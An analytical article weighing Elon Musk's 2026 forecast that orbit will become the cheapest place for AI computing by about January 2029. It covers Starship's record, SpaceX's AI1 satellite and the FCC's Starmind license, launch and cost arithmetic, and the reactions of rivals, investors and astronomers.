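| When Musk spoke or wrote | Time until orbit is cheapest | Date this implies |
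|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025, investment forum | Four or five years | Late 2029 to late 2030 |
| December 2025, post on X | Less than three years | Before December 2028 |
| 22 January 2026, Davos | Two years, three at the latest | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| 2 February 2026, memo on buying xAI | Two to three years | February 2028 to February 2029 |
| 5 February 2026, podcast interview | "36 months, but probably closer to 30 months" | August 2028 to February 2029 |

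Musk therefore brought his forecast forward by one to two years within a few weeks in late 2025. Starship did not fly between October 2025 and May 2026, so a test flight does not explain the change. In the February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Musk kept almost the same final deadline but moved the earliest date from January to August 2028.

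SpaceX's prospectus put the first launch of an orbital data center in 2028 at the earliest (Ehsan, 2026, *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*). On the August 2026 earnings call, Musk said SpaceX planned to launch orbiting data centers in 2027 (Michigan Public, 2026, *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth*). In a 24 August post quoted by OODA Loop, he promised a launch "in Q4 next year, with significant scale in 2028".

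*SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, also gave 2027 as the date at an investor conference in September. One report in November attributed an earlier date to Musk, the third quarter of 2027, but his own post is better evidence. A launch in the last quarter of 2027 would leave 13 to 16 months for orbit to become the cheapest place for AI.

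Musk has also made a version of the claim that is easier to defend because it has no date. Griessel quotes him as saying that AI in space makes sense "as soon as the cost to orbit drops to a low number".

### His record with Starship

Musk has made dated forecasts about Starship since 2017, when the rocket had another name. Some of the best known turned out as follows:

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
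|---|---|---|
| September 2017: two cargo ships land on Mars | 2022 | No Starship has flown to Mars |
| September 2019: Starship reaches orbit in less than six months | March 2020 | Nearly orbital speed in March 2024, orbit in September 2026 |
| February 2022: a flight costs less than $10 million in two or three years | February 2025 | No ship has flown twice |
| April 2024: 80–90% chance of catching a booster that year | December 2024 | SpaceX caught one in October, at the first attempt |
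| August 2026: a ship catch possibly on the next flight | Late August 2026 | SpaceX caught a ship in November |
| August 2026: an attempt to catch both stages that year | December 2026 | SpaceX tried in November and lost the booster |

The two August forecasts come from Stock Alarm's transcript of the earnings call. Musk called the ship catch only a possibility, so that date was not a firm promise. SpaceX also deliberately kept its early flights just short of orbit, so that a ship it could not control would fall back by itself. March 2024 is therefore the fairer date for judging the 2019 forecast, which was still four years late by that measure.

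When Musk forecasts a test that is already close, SpaceX tends to be on time or a few months late. His forecasts of events several years away have been much less reliable. The most relevant is his forecast of a $10 million flight because, like the Davos forecast, it predicted a low cost within two or three years and depended on reusing both rocket stages. Almost five years later, it has not come true. If the Davos forecast took just as long, it would come true no earlier than November 2030.

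This short list leaves out SpaceX's successes with Falcon 9, which many competitors once thought impossible. Musk has often been right about what SpaceX could eventually do, but his Davos claim has a three-year deadline.

### The satellite and its computer

Eight days after the Davos session, SpaceX applied to the FCC for permission to operate orbital data centers. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a system of up to one million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km. Some would fly in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30° to the equator, where satellites spend more time in shadow. In the application, SpaceX called the system a first step toward a civilization that can use the Sun's full power. SpaceX bought xAI three days after applying and named the constellation Starmind in June.

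SpaceX also presented its first satellite design, AI1, in June. It has a computer in the middle, with large solar panels and radiators on either side, and supplies the computer with 120 kW on average and a reported 150 kW at peak. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that Starmind satellites will be 70–75 m across, slightly more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747. SpaceX plans to build them at a new factory called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas.

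The computer is Kyber Galaxy, which Nvidia designed with SpaceX and announced on 1 December, according to Jewett (2026) in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*. It links 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 CPUs, as Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack does on the ground, but takes up a third of the space. Space.com, quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026), reports that it can also recover from errors caused by single particles of radiation.

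Kyber Galaxy makes inference in orbit more plausible, because one satellite would carry a rack's worth of closely linked chips. Power may still be a constraint. If Kyber Galaxy draws 140 kW, the rating of a modern Nvidia rack, AI1 could run it at full speed only when its panels produce close to their peak.

The announcement also gives a first hint of AI1's weight. *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kyber Galaxy weighs about half a metric ton, or about 4 kg per kilowatt at 120 kW. Adding Parrack and Moorhouse's lightest panels and radiator brings the total to 15 kg per kilowatt. That already exceeds the 10 kg per kilowatt in Musk's memo, before counting structure, thrusters and fuel.

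But AI1 might still weigh less than 22 kg per kilowatt, the break-even weight in the worked example with Musk's launch price. That limit would leave about 840 kg per satellite for everything else. Turyshev's ranges for structure, thrusters and fuel, scaled up to AI1's power, total roughly 340–1,440 kg. The target is demanding, and it assumes panels and radiators lighter than any that have flown at this size.

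The chips will also be somewhat old when they reach orbit. Vera Rubin is Nvidia's 2026 generation. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, a Rubin chip launched in late 2027 will do almost 30% less work per watt than the newest chips on the ground.

### What the license allows

The FCC approved Starmind on 25 November 2026, in order DA 26-1273. Most of the satellites' traffic will travel by laser, which needs no radio license, so the order covers only a backup radio system for controlling them in an emergency. Riley (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*, lists the main conditions:

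- The satellites must fly in six bands of altitude between 500 and 1,002 km, about half the maximum height SpaceX requested.
- The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding space debris only below 600 km, and four of the six bands are higher. SpaceX must file a final debris plan and have its license modified before it uses them.
- The FCC postponed a decision on moving some old satellites into disposal orbits instead of letting them burn up within five years, because SpaceX had not supplied enough information.
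- SpaceX must have one satellite working by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040. If it misses any of these deadlines, it loses the license.

The 2033 deadline is a legal limit, not a forecast by the FCC or SpaceX of when the first launch will happen. Regulators set such deadlines to stop companies from reserving radio frequencies they never use. SpaceX asked for an exemption. The FCC did not grant one, but it gave SpaceX more time than its normal rules allow, which require half of a constellation to be deployed within six years and all of it within nine.

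The FCC's altitude limits slightly reduce the sunlight the satellites would get. SpaceX's figure of more than 99% sunlight requires an altitude of roughly 1,110 km, which is above the highest band the FCC approved.

The license already lets SpaceX launch thousands of satellites into the lower bands, more than it could plausibly launch by January 2029, so the license matters less to the Davos claim than its size suggests. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) reports that the FCC is still reviewing competitors' proposals. Any of these could also make Musk's claim come true, since he said "space" without specifying SpaceX.

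### The launches behind 100 GW a year

In its prospectus, SpaceX sets a goal of adding 100 GW of orbital computing a year and says that this would take thousands of launches a year. The number depends on how heavy the satellites are:

flights per year = kilowatts added per year × kg per kW ÷ payload in kg

| Satellite weight | Mass to launch in a year | Flights with 100 tons each | One launch every |
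|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg/kW | 1 million tons | 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| 22 kg/kW | 2.2 million tons | 22,000 | 24 minutes |
| 40 kg/kW | 4 million tons | 40,000 | 13 minutes |

Fewer than 10,000 flights would be enough only if Starship carried more than 100 tons or the satellites weighed even less than Musk assumes.

SpaceX's Falcon rockets now deliver about 2,500 tons a year, and Musk estimated on the August call that the rest of the world launches about 300. He expects Starship to raise SpaceX's total to more than a million tons a year, and possibly 10 million, as Fortune (2026) also reported. *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the call, also includes a nearer target of at least one Starship launch a day in about a year. At 100 tons per launch, one launch a day would deliver only 36,500 tons a year, enough for 3.7 GW using Musk's figure for weight per kilowatt or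 0.9 GW using Turyshev's.

Federal environmental approvals granted by early 2026 allow up to 145 Starship launches a year, with 25 from Texas, 44 from Kennedy Space Center and 76 from Cape Canaveral. The 100 GW goal would take 69 times as many even with the lightest satellites, so SpaceX would need many more launch sites, or regulators would have to accept far more noise and airspace closures. The approvals still leave ample room for the next two years, since SpaceX's best Starship pace so far is equivalent to 11 flights a year.

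The goal also exceeds what the new license allows. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the capacity of the whole constellation at 120 GW, or 120 kW for each of the million satellites. Adding 100 GW a year would reach that limit in about 14 months. If satellites last five years, keeping a million working would require SpaceX to replace 200,000 a year, or 24 GW of capacity. To add 100 GW every year, it would need a license for more satellites, or satellites several times as powerful as AI1.

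Chip supply is another limit. 100 GW would take about 833,000 satellites of 120 kW each, with 60 million Rubin GPUs between them. That is three times as many AI chips as the five biggest designers had delivered in total by the end of 2025. Most of the customers for new chips will be on the ground.

### Whether orbit can be cheap without volume

Musk's Davos claim requires only one orbital system that does the same work for less money than any system on the ground. A few hundred satellites could satisfy it in principle, without reaching 100 GW a year, so the huge numbers above are evidence against the wider plan but not directly against the claim.

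The deadline is hard to meet because space hardware gets cheap mostly through volume. Volume is easier to reach for rockets, because Starship can carry the Starlink satellites that SpaceX wants to launch anyway. SpaceX has no other product that would pay for the data center satellite factory. AI1 can use the same lasers, thrusters and solar cells as Starlink, but it also needs radiators and a computer module that no Starlink has.

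Suppose, for illustration, that designing and testing AI1 and equipping its factory cost $5 billion, a third of what SpaceX has spent on Starship:

| AI1 satellites built | IT power | Share of the $5 billion per kW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 MW | $417,000 |
| 1,000 | 120 MW | $41,700 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 GW | $4,200 |
| 100,000 | 12 GW | $420 |

All the infrastructure of a ground data center costs about $20,000 per kilowatt. If SpaceX built 1,000 satellites, development alone would cost twice that per kilowatt. The company would need to build roughly 10,000 before development became a modest part of the total cost.

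SpaceX could reasonably answer that it has already spent much of this money, and that its decision to build another satellite should depend only on what that satellite costs. By that measure, orbit could be the cheapest place to add capacity long before SpaceX had recovered its development costs. But parts also get cheaper with volume, as suppliers and workers gain experience, so the hundredth satellite would still be expensive.

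How many satellites SpaceX can launch in time depends on Starship. The following table assumes that data center launches begin on 1 October 2027, the earliest date consistent with Musk's post, and that every Starship from then until January 2029 carries 100 tons of data center satellites. The second assumption is generous, because SpaceX also wants to launch Starlinks.

| Launch rate | Flights by January 2029 | Capacity at 10 kg/kW | Capacity at 40 kg/kW |
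|---|---|---|---|
| 11 a year, the best pace so far | 14 | 140 MW | 35 MW |
| 145 a year, the approved maximum | 190 | 1.9 GW | 475 MW |
| One a day, Musk's target | 480 | 4.8 GW | 1.2 GW |

At its present pace, SpaceX could launch at most about 1,200 AI1 satellites by January 2029, and probably closer to 300. To launch 10,000 by then, it would have to fly almost daily, unless the satellites are as light as Musk says.

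Griessel reports that SpaceX wants 5–10 GW of data center capacity on Earth by 2027, more than it could put in orbit by January 2029 even with a launch every day. SpaceX is therefore not relying on orbit for most of its computing in this period. This is consistent with Musk's claim, since a company can build what is available now while it waits for something cheaper.

According to 瓦砾村夫's account of the August call, SpaceX may install a simplified version of the satellites' computing system on the ground. If a compact, mass-produced design saves money, the ground version would also be cheaper, and it wouldn't need the solar panels, radiators or launch. Orbital data centers would then have to beat a lower cost on the ground.

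### The steps that remain

Several things have to go right before orbit can be the cheapest place for AI, and most of them depend on the one before:

| Step | State in early December 2026 | Needed by | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch both stages of the new Starship | Ship caught once, booster not yet | Early 2027 | A few months |
| Fly both stages again with little repair | Not yet tried with the new version | Autumn 2027 | 10 months |
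| Build and test AI1 with its Kyber Galaxy computer | Design public, factory planned | Autumn 2027 | 10 months |
| Launch the first AI1 satellites | Promised for the last quarter of 2027 | December 2027 | 10–13 months |
| Fly each Starship about six times, for $220 per kilogram | No ship has flown twice | Mid-2028 | 18 months |
| Produce AI1 cheaply and in the thousands | Not started | Late 2028 | 24 months |
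| Run customers' work for less than the ground charges | Not started | January 2029 | 25 months |

SpaceX could meet its date for the first AI1 launch without reusing all of Starship, either by discarding the whole rocket or by reusing only the booster. But by Parrack and Moorhouse's figures, reusing only the booster is not enough to reach Musk's launch price, so SpaceX would have to fly both stages repeatedly by 2028.

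The schedule leaves almost no room for delay. If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance of finishing on time and none affected the others, the chance of all seven finishing on time would be about one in five. The real odds could be better, because a team that solves one problem is more likely to solve the next, and SpaceX works on several at once. They could also be worse, because 80% is generous for a company that has often been years late with steps of this size. Money is a smaller obstacle. SpaceX made $18.4 billion of capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Michigan Public. That is enough to buy the chips for roughly a gigawatt.

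The last step is the hardest to check. A low price would be weak evidence, because SpaceX could sell orbital computing at a loss to attract customers. It could also use the computing only for its own chatbot and publish no price. A better test would compare the cost of building and launching each satellite with the work it completes before it fails.

Some of that evidence cannot exist by the deadline. To show a failure rate below 1% a year, SpaceX would need 300 satellite-years of operation without a loss. If it launches AI1 satellites at a steady rate from late 2027, it would need roughly 500 in orbit by January 2029 to reach that total, and none of them would have run for much more than a year. The first AI1 will not be five years old until late 2032, so any cost SpaceX reports by January 2029 will depend on an assumption about how long the satellites last.

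## How the claim was received

Nobody can test Musk's forecast before 2029, so rivals, investors and regulators had to judge it on his reasons and record. Most who commented publicly expected data centers to go to orbit eventually, but few accepted his three-year timeline.

### The first weeks

The National (2026) described Fink as well aware of Musk's "penchant for seemingly fanciful predictions", but Fink did not press him on the orbital data center claim. He asked instead whether Musk had ever planned to travel to Mars.

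Journalists led with different parts of the session. Brezar's headline was about robots, and Combs's was about satellites and aliens. pv magazine, which covers the solar industry, focused on data centers in space and quoted Musk's reasoning at length. Business Today (2026) also led with AI in space and repeated Musk's figure of more than 1,000 GW of new solar power a year in China, which is about three times the real figure.

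The claim received closer scrutiny in February, after SpaceX bought xAI and Musk repeated the forecast. A CNN article of 4 February, *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026), contrasted his date with a much later one from Deutsche Bank and noted that he often promises technology earlier than it arrives. Two weeks later, Goldman (2026), in *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*, quoted the Davos forecast and asked four specialists about the plan.

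Jeff Thornburg, who led the development of SpaceX's Raptor engine and now runs Portal Space Systems, gave the most sympathetic response. Like Musk, he called the idea "a no-brainer", and he warned against betting on Musk to fail. But he said the huge solar arrays it needs did not exist yet, and that Starship was years away from flying often enough. Josep Miquel Jornet, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, thought two to three years was "not realistic at the scale being promised" and expected a handful of satellites at most. His objection applies more to the million-satellite plan than to the Davos forecast, in which Musk gave no scale.

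Some of the specialists made technical errors that understated or overstated the obstacles. Boon Ooi of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute said that 1 GW would take about one square kilometer of solar panels. Only 1.36 GW of sunlight falls on that area, so the panels would have to convert almost three-quarters of it, and even good ones convert about 30%. Turyshev's estimate is 5.6 square kilometers, several times Ooi's figure. Jornet overstated the cooling problem when he said that nothing in space can take heat away, because radiators already do so on every large satellite.

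### Rival companies

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, answered a question about the plan at a conference in San Francisco the day after SpaceX announced the purchase of xAI. His main objection was the cost of transport. "I don't know if you've seen a rack of servers lately: They're heavy," he said (Oreskovic, 2026, *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman pushes back*). Finviz's *Amazon Web Services CEO Says Space-Based Data Centers 'Not Economical'* reported that he said a rack weighs around a thousand pounds and called the idea "just not economical".

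Launching a thousand-pound (about 450 kg) rack costs some $680,000 at today's $1,500 per kilogram, less than half the cost of its computing hardware by van Berkel's figures. The panels, radiators and structure around it weigh far more. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a 120 kW satellite weighs 4.8 tons and costs $7.2 million to launch. Garman was therefore right about cost at current prices, though for a different reason. Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* reports that he still expects orbital data centers to happen, only later than their supporters say.

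Sam Altman of OpenAI took a similar position at an AI summit in Delhi in February. He called orbital data centers "ridiculous" for now but added, "It will make sense someday." According to Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*, he cited the cost of launch and the difficulty of repairing a broken part in orbit.

By July the argument had become personal. After Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets, Musk called Altman a scammer on X. Altman replied that Musk was the one selling stock market investors on "short-term space datacenters", and Musk answered, "We start flying them next year." He was promising investors an earlier launch than SpaceX had in its prospectus, which gave 2028 as the earliest date. Daring Fireball's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk Argue Over Who’s Running the Bigger Scam* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

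Masayoshi Son, who heads the investment company SoftBank, said at a company meeting in June that orbital data centers mainly save electricity, which is a tiny part of a data center's cost next to chips and other hardware (Fortune, 2026). His objection fits the cost figures better than the others do. Van Berkel's figures support him on electricity, but he left out the building, the cooling plant and the grid connection, costs that an orbital data center would also avoid.

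All three men had reasons to doubt Musk in public. Amazon has more than 900 data centers and is building a satellite network to compete with Starlink. OpenAI competes with Musk's chatbot, and SoftBank is a main backer of Stargate, OpenAI's program to build data centers on the ground. Jeff Bezos has interests on both sides because he founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin. He has described orbital data centers as a possible next step for space ventures that benefit Earth.

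Nvidia, which can sell chips for data centers on Earth or in orbit, changed its position the most. In late 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang called the idea a "dream" (3DTested, *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk says AI compute in space*). On an earnings call in February 2026, he said that the economics "are poor today" but would improve (Shaikh, 2026, *Jensen Huang Thinks Orbital Datacenters Have Poor Economics Right Now*). Three weeks later, Nvidia announced its first AI module for space, and in December it presented Kyber Galaxy, the computer it designed with SpaceX.

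Huang told investors that he would rather prepare for a boom that never comes than miss one that does, according to New Space Economy, so his reason for taking part does not depend on Musk being right. Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*, suspects another motive for the December announcement, which came on the day Huang testified before Congress and after Nvidia's shares had fallen about 30% in six months. That might explain why Nvidia chose that day, but designing a server for space takes much longer than a spell of bad news lasts. Nvidia (2026) says in the announcement that the system will run inference and analyze satellite images, the two kinds of work that suit orbit best.

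### Google's satellite and the factor of 100

Google launched its first Project Suncatcher satellite on 1 October 2026, on a SpaceX rocket. *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026) describes the satellite as the size of a refrigerator. Google built it with the satellite company Planet and plans a year of experiments, according to *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

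The satellite carries four of Google's TPU chips but generates about 1 kW, so it can run only one at a time, for about 20 minutes. One has run Gemma 4, a Google language model, which wrote a haiku about being in space. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* points out that Starcloud had an Nvidia H100 running AI models in orbit a year earlier. Both satellites show that ordinary AI chips work in space, which few critics had denied, but neither is large enough to test what large-scale computing there would cost.

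A few weeks after the launch, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, told a conference in Napa Valley that an orbital data center might cost up to 100 times as much as one on the ground. "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial," she said, according to The Information. Her figure became the most quoted number in the debate, although reports of it include no breakdown.

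She compared data centers in space with data centers on the ground, but the result depends on which costs she included. The short seller Jim Chanos took her to mean the whole facility and calculated a cost of $5 trillion per gigawatt, or $5 million per kilowatt. That is about 55 times the estimate based on Futurum's figures, which puts the satellite, launch and chips at $91,000 per kilowatt at today's prices. Launching even Turyshev's heaviest satellite at Falcon 9's list price adds only about $200,000 per kilowatt. A cost of $5 million per kilowatt is plausible for a custom-built 1 kW test satellite, but not for a mass-produced fleet.

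Corio may have meant only the power supply, since that is her job. Grid electricity costs about $3,000 per kilowatt over five years, and 100 times that is $300,000, which is closer to what a heavy satellite launched on a Falcon 9 would cost today. But this is a guess, and it does not match how The Information reported her remark. Free Press Journal's *Space-Based Data Centres Could Cost Up To 100 Times More* (2026) cites an expert interviewed by NPR who also spoke of a factor of "10, maybe 100", but for the cost and complexity of tasks such as repairing hardware in orbit, not for whole data centers.

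Her "up to" makes 100 an upper limit, so the remark is compatible with most analysts' estimates of 2.5 to 4 times. It is weak evidence about the cost of orbital computing in 2029. Her comments about data centers on the ground are more informative, because she buys power there. She said the United States has enough electricity and that the real bottlenecks are permits and the studies done before a grid connection, which are delays that supporters of orbital data centers hope to avoid.

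The investment site TIKR combined her figure with the SpaceX finance chief's statement that new computing capacity pays for itself in less than a year at current rents. If capacity in orbit cost 100 times as much and earned the same rent, it would take up to a century to pay back, far longer than a satellite lasts. At 2.8 times the cost of capacity on the ground, the ratio estimated from Futurum's figures, it would take less than three years. SpaceX could therefore make money from orbital computing while rents stay high, even if computing on the ground remained much cheaper.

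### Investors

SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in June 2026 in the largest share offering in history, which valued the company at $1.8 trillion, according to The Nightly. Its market value passed $2.5 trillion in the first week of trading, Fortune reported. By 10 July the shares had fallen to $145.30, below the $150 at which they began trading. In early November the company was again worth about $1.8 trillion.

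These prices are weak evidence of whether investors believed the Davos forecast. Buyers were also paying for Starlink, the launch business and xAI, and nobody can tell how much of the share price reflects orbital data centers. An investor could also think the shares were worth buying even if the plan had only a modest chance of working sometime in the 2030s.

Some investors argued for orbit directly. Jordi Visser of 22V Research said in June that building data centers on land "might be at this point more complicated" than building them in space (Liverance, 2026, *Good News For SpaceX Investors*). His claim is about difficulty rather than cost, and it rests on the permits and grid queues that Corio described. Chanos called the idea "AI snake oil". He makes money when the shares he bets against fall, so he has as much of a stake as SpaceX's shareholders do.

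Starcloud depends far more on orbital computing than SpaceX does, because it has no other business. Before Starcloud's first launch, Robinson-Johnson reported that the company had raised $21 million after leaving the startup program Y Combinator in 2024. Chief executive Philip Johnston told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that a visit to SpaceX's Starship factory persuaded him that launch costs would fall far enough. In Sequoia's *Greetings, Earthlings*, he predicts that orbital computing will cost less than computing on the ground within a few years and attract close to a trillion dollars of investment a year. His forecast does not independently support Musk's, because it relies on SpaceX to deliver cheap launches on time.

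### What the prospectus warned

The contrast between Musk's speeches and SpaceX's filing drew wide comment. In April, Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quoted a draft of the prospectus, the document a company must give to buyers of its new shares. The draft said that orbital AI computing was at an early stage, relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". It also warned that the satellites could fail in the "harsh and unpredictable environment of space", and that any delay to Starship would hold back the company's growth. Reuters reported these warnings alongside Musk's remarks at Davos.

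US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to include such warnings about the main risks to their business, and buyers can sue if a company leaves out an important one. The warnings also protect the company, because courts are less likely to find an optimistic forecast misleading if the same document clearly explains what could go wrong. Congress gave companies extra legal protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded first share offerings, so a company going public has a strong reason to list all the risks its lawyers can identify.

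SpaceX's warning is weak evidence that orbital computing will fail. It gives no probability, and the company would have had to include something like it even if its engineers were confident. But the warning does conflict with Musk's certainty at Davos. His "three at the latest" allowed for no failure, and SpaceX would not repeat that certainty in a document it could be sued over.

The prospectus gives a launch date of 2028 at the earliest, which left SpaceX little more than a year, at best, to meet Musk's deadline. This date is better evidence than the warning, because lawyers had no need to add it.

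### Musk's stake in the forecast

Musk made the forecast eight days before SpaceX applied for its satellite license, eleven days before it bought xAI and five months before it sold shares. He controls the company and gains when its valuation rises. If orbital computing accounts for only 1% of a $1.8 trillion valuation, it is worth $18 billion to shareholders, more than SpaceX has spent developing Starship.

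Musk's financial stake gives readers a reason to check his numbers, but it does not make them wrong. He knows what SpaceX pays to build and launch a satellite, which outsiders have to guess, and the company will lose heavily if it builds the satellites and they turn out too expensive. His stake matters more for the date than for the idea, because a market that opens in 2028 supports the share price today much more than one that opens in 2038. He therefore benefits from naming an early year even if he sincerely expects orbital computing to become the cheapest option eventually.

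Google's position shows that the participants are hard to sort by interest. TechRadar reports that its parent company, Alphabet, owned about 6% of SpaceX at the end of 2025 and has reportedly discussed launching more satellites with SpaceX. Corio therefore cast doubt on a business in which her employer has a large investment. This makes her skepticism more credible, but it doesn't make her number more credible.

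### Astronomers, competitors and the night sky

Other objections concerned the harm the satellites would do to astronomy. When SpaceX applied to the FCC for its license, the American Astronomical Society petitioned the agency to refuse, and astronomers' organizations in Europe also objected. Sunlight reflected from a satellite leaves a bright streak across a telescope's image. Satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit are especially disruptive because they are still in full sunlight when they pass over places where the sky is getting dark.

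In its March reply to the objections, SpaceX set a target of keeping the satellites fainter than magnitude 7, which it described as barely visible in the darkest skies. Astronomers' organizations had asked for that limit. Meeting it would protect the view for people without telescopes, but large telescopes can record objects millions of times fainter, so the satellites would still leave streaks in their images. SpaceX also argued that the FCC has no authority to regulate brightness.

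Amazon and the satellite company Viasat also asked the FCC to refuse the license. Amazon argued that SpaceX was unlikely ever to launch the constellation and that the constellation would shut out competitors. SpaceX called this a contradiction, but a company can hold back rivals by reserving orbital space it never uses. SpaceX argued more convincingly that it had not asked for exclusive rights to any orbit. Blue Origin accepted that several companies could share low orbits and asked the FCC to state in the license that SpaceX had no right to particular orbits.

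Amazon also warned of a "wall of satellites" that would block other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that its system would fill only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. That percentage understates the crowding, because the satellites would be concentrated in narrow bands. In one band, SpaceX's example layout has 11,131 satellites in each ring around the Earth, or one every 4 km, so a satellite would pass any point on the ring about every half second. Still, each ring is thin, and SpaceX publishes the positions of its satellites, so other companies could aim their rockets past it.

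Satellites that stop responding are a greater danger, because they cannot steer away from collisions. SpaceX says it has only one inactive satellite in orbit out of more than 10,000. But Starlink satellites fly so low that a dead one falls into the atmosphere within a few years, which keeps that number small. All the satellites in the example layout would fly above 680 km, where a dead one can remain for decades. If one in a thousand failed, a constellation of a million would leave 1,000 uncontrolled satellites, each about as wide as a large airliner. The FCC has not yet accepted SpaceX's debris plan for those heights.

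### Pollution from launch and reentry

SpaceX calls orbital data centers the most environmentally responsible way to meet demand for AI. It has a good case on carbon dioxide from electricity. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,100 tons of methane, which produces about 3,000 tons of carbon dioxide. If the rocket carried 100 tons of satellites weighing 40 kg per kilowatt of computing, it would put 2.5 MW of computing in orbit. An efficient gas plant would emit about 44,000 tons to supply the same power for five years, around 15 times as much. This rough comparison leaves out emissions from making the satellites. It also leaves out the soot that rockets release high in the atmosphere, which does more harm than soot near the ground.

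Reentry is the weaker part of SpaceX's case. If satellites last five years, a constellation of a million would send 200,000 of them into the atmosphere every year. At 120 kW each and 40 kg per kilowatt, those 200,000 would weigh 960,000 tons, almost 100 times the amount that was enough to affect the ozone layer in the simulation van Berkel cites. Even at Musk's 10 kg per kilowatt, they would weigh 24 times that amount.

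SpaceX acknowledges that scientists don't yet understand these effects well. It promises to start with far fewer satellites, measure the effects and make changes before it launches more. Environmental groups and astronomers wanted the FCC to review the effects first. SpaceX replied that the federal law on environmental reviews does not cover activities whose effects occur entirely outside the United States, and that other agencies already review its launches. The first argument is more convincing for satellites in orbit than for their remains, because particles from reentry spread through the atmosphere worldwide, including over the United States.

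Concerns about collisions, reentry and astronomy remained when the FCC approved the constellation in November, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). These concerns do not refute the Davos forecast, because Musk presumably meant the cost to the operator when he said "lowest cost." Ground data centers also harm others, for example through the exhaust from xAI's turbines in Memphis. Counting these harms would raise the cost of both orbital and ground data centers, but nobody knows enough about reentry to say by how much.

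### How opinion changed during 2026

Support for orbital data centers grew faster than support for Musk's three-year timeline. Early in the year, the specialists Goldman interviewed expected small pilot projects by 2030. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had hoped to have a TPU in orbit in 2027, according to Particle.news' *Tech Leaders Push Space Data Centers*. Google launched four in 2026. Nvidia, which had earlier called the idea a dream, began designing a computer for it.

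The dates that people outside SpaceX gave hardly moved. Bezos's estimate in the table comes from Particle.news and Pichai's from an interview reported by Quartz:

| Who | When they spoke | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos, Blue Origin | Late 2025 | Data centers in space in 10 to 20 years |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Late 2025 | A more normal way to build in "a decade or so" |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | January 2026 | Cheapest by January 2029 |
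| Deutsche Bank | February 2026 | Close to the ground's cost well into the 2030s |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | No importance at scale this decade |
| Jeff Thornburg, Portal Space Systems | February 2026 | A working system in three to five years, mass production after 2030 |
| Travis Beals, Google | October 2026 | Not cheaper than the ground within five years |

Only Musk, Deutsche Bank and Beals gave dates that concerned cost. The others predicted when orbital data centers would exist, become common or matter, which could happen before or after they become the cheapest option. Beals leads Project Suncatcher and had reason to sound hopeful when he spoke on the day of its first launch. He still did not expect orbit to be cheaper before October 2031, almost three years after Musk's deadline.

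Musk has become less specific about cost. In Nvidia's December announcement, he said that the "most economically compelling place to put compute will be space", without saying when. He has been bolder about quantity, saying in a post reported by TechRadar that around the end of 2028, SpaceX will probably start adding more computing capacity in orbit each month than is added on the ground. He may have been counting only SpaceX's own data centers on the ground. If the company were adding 5 GW a year there by then, matching that in orbit would take about 42 Starship flights a month with satellites as light as Musk expects, or 167 at 40 kg per kilowatt, compared with about one a month at SpaceX's best pace so far.
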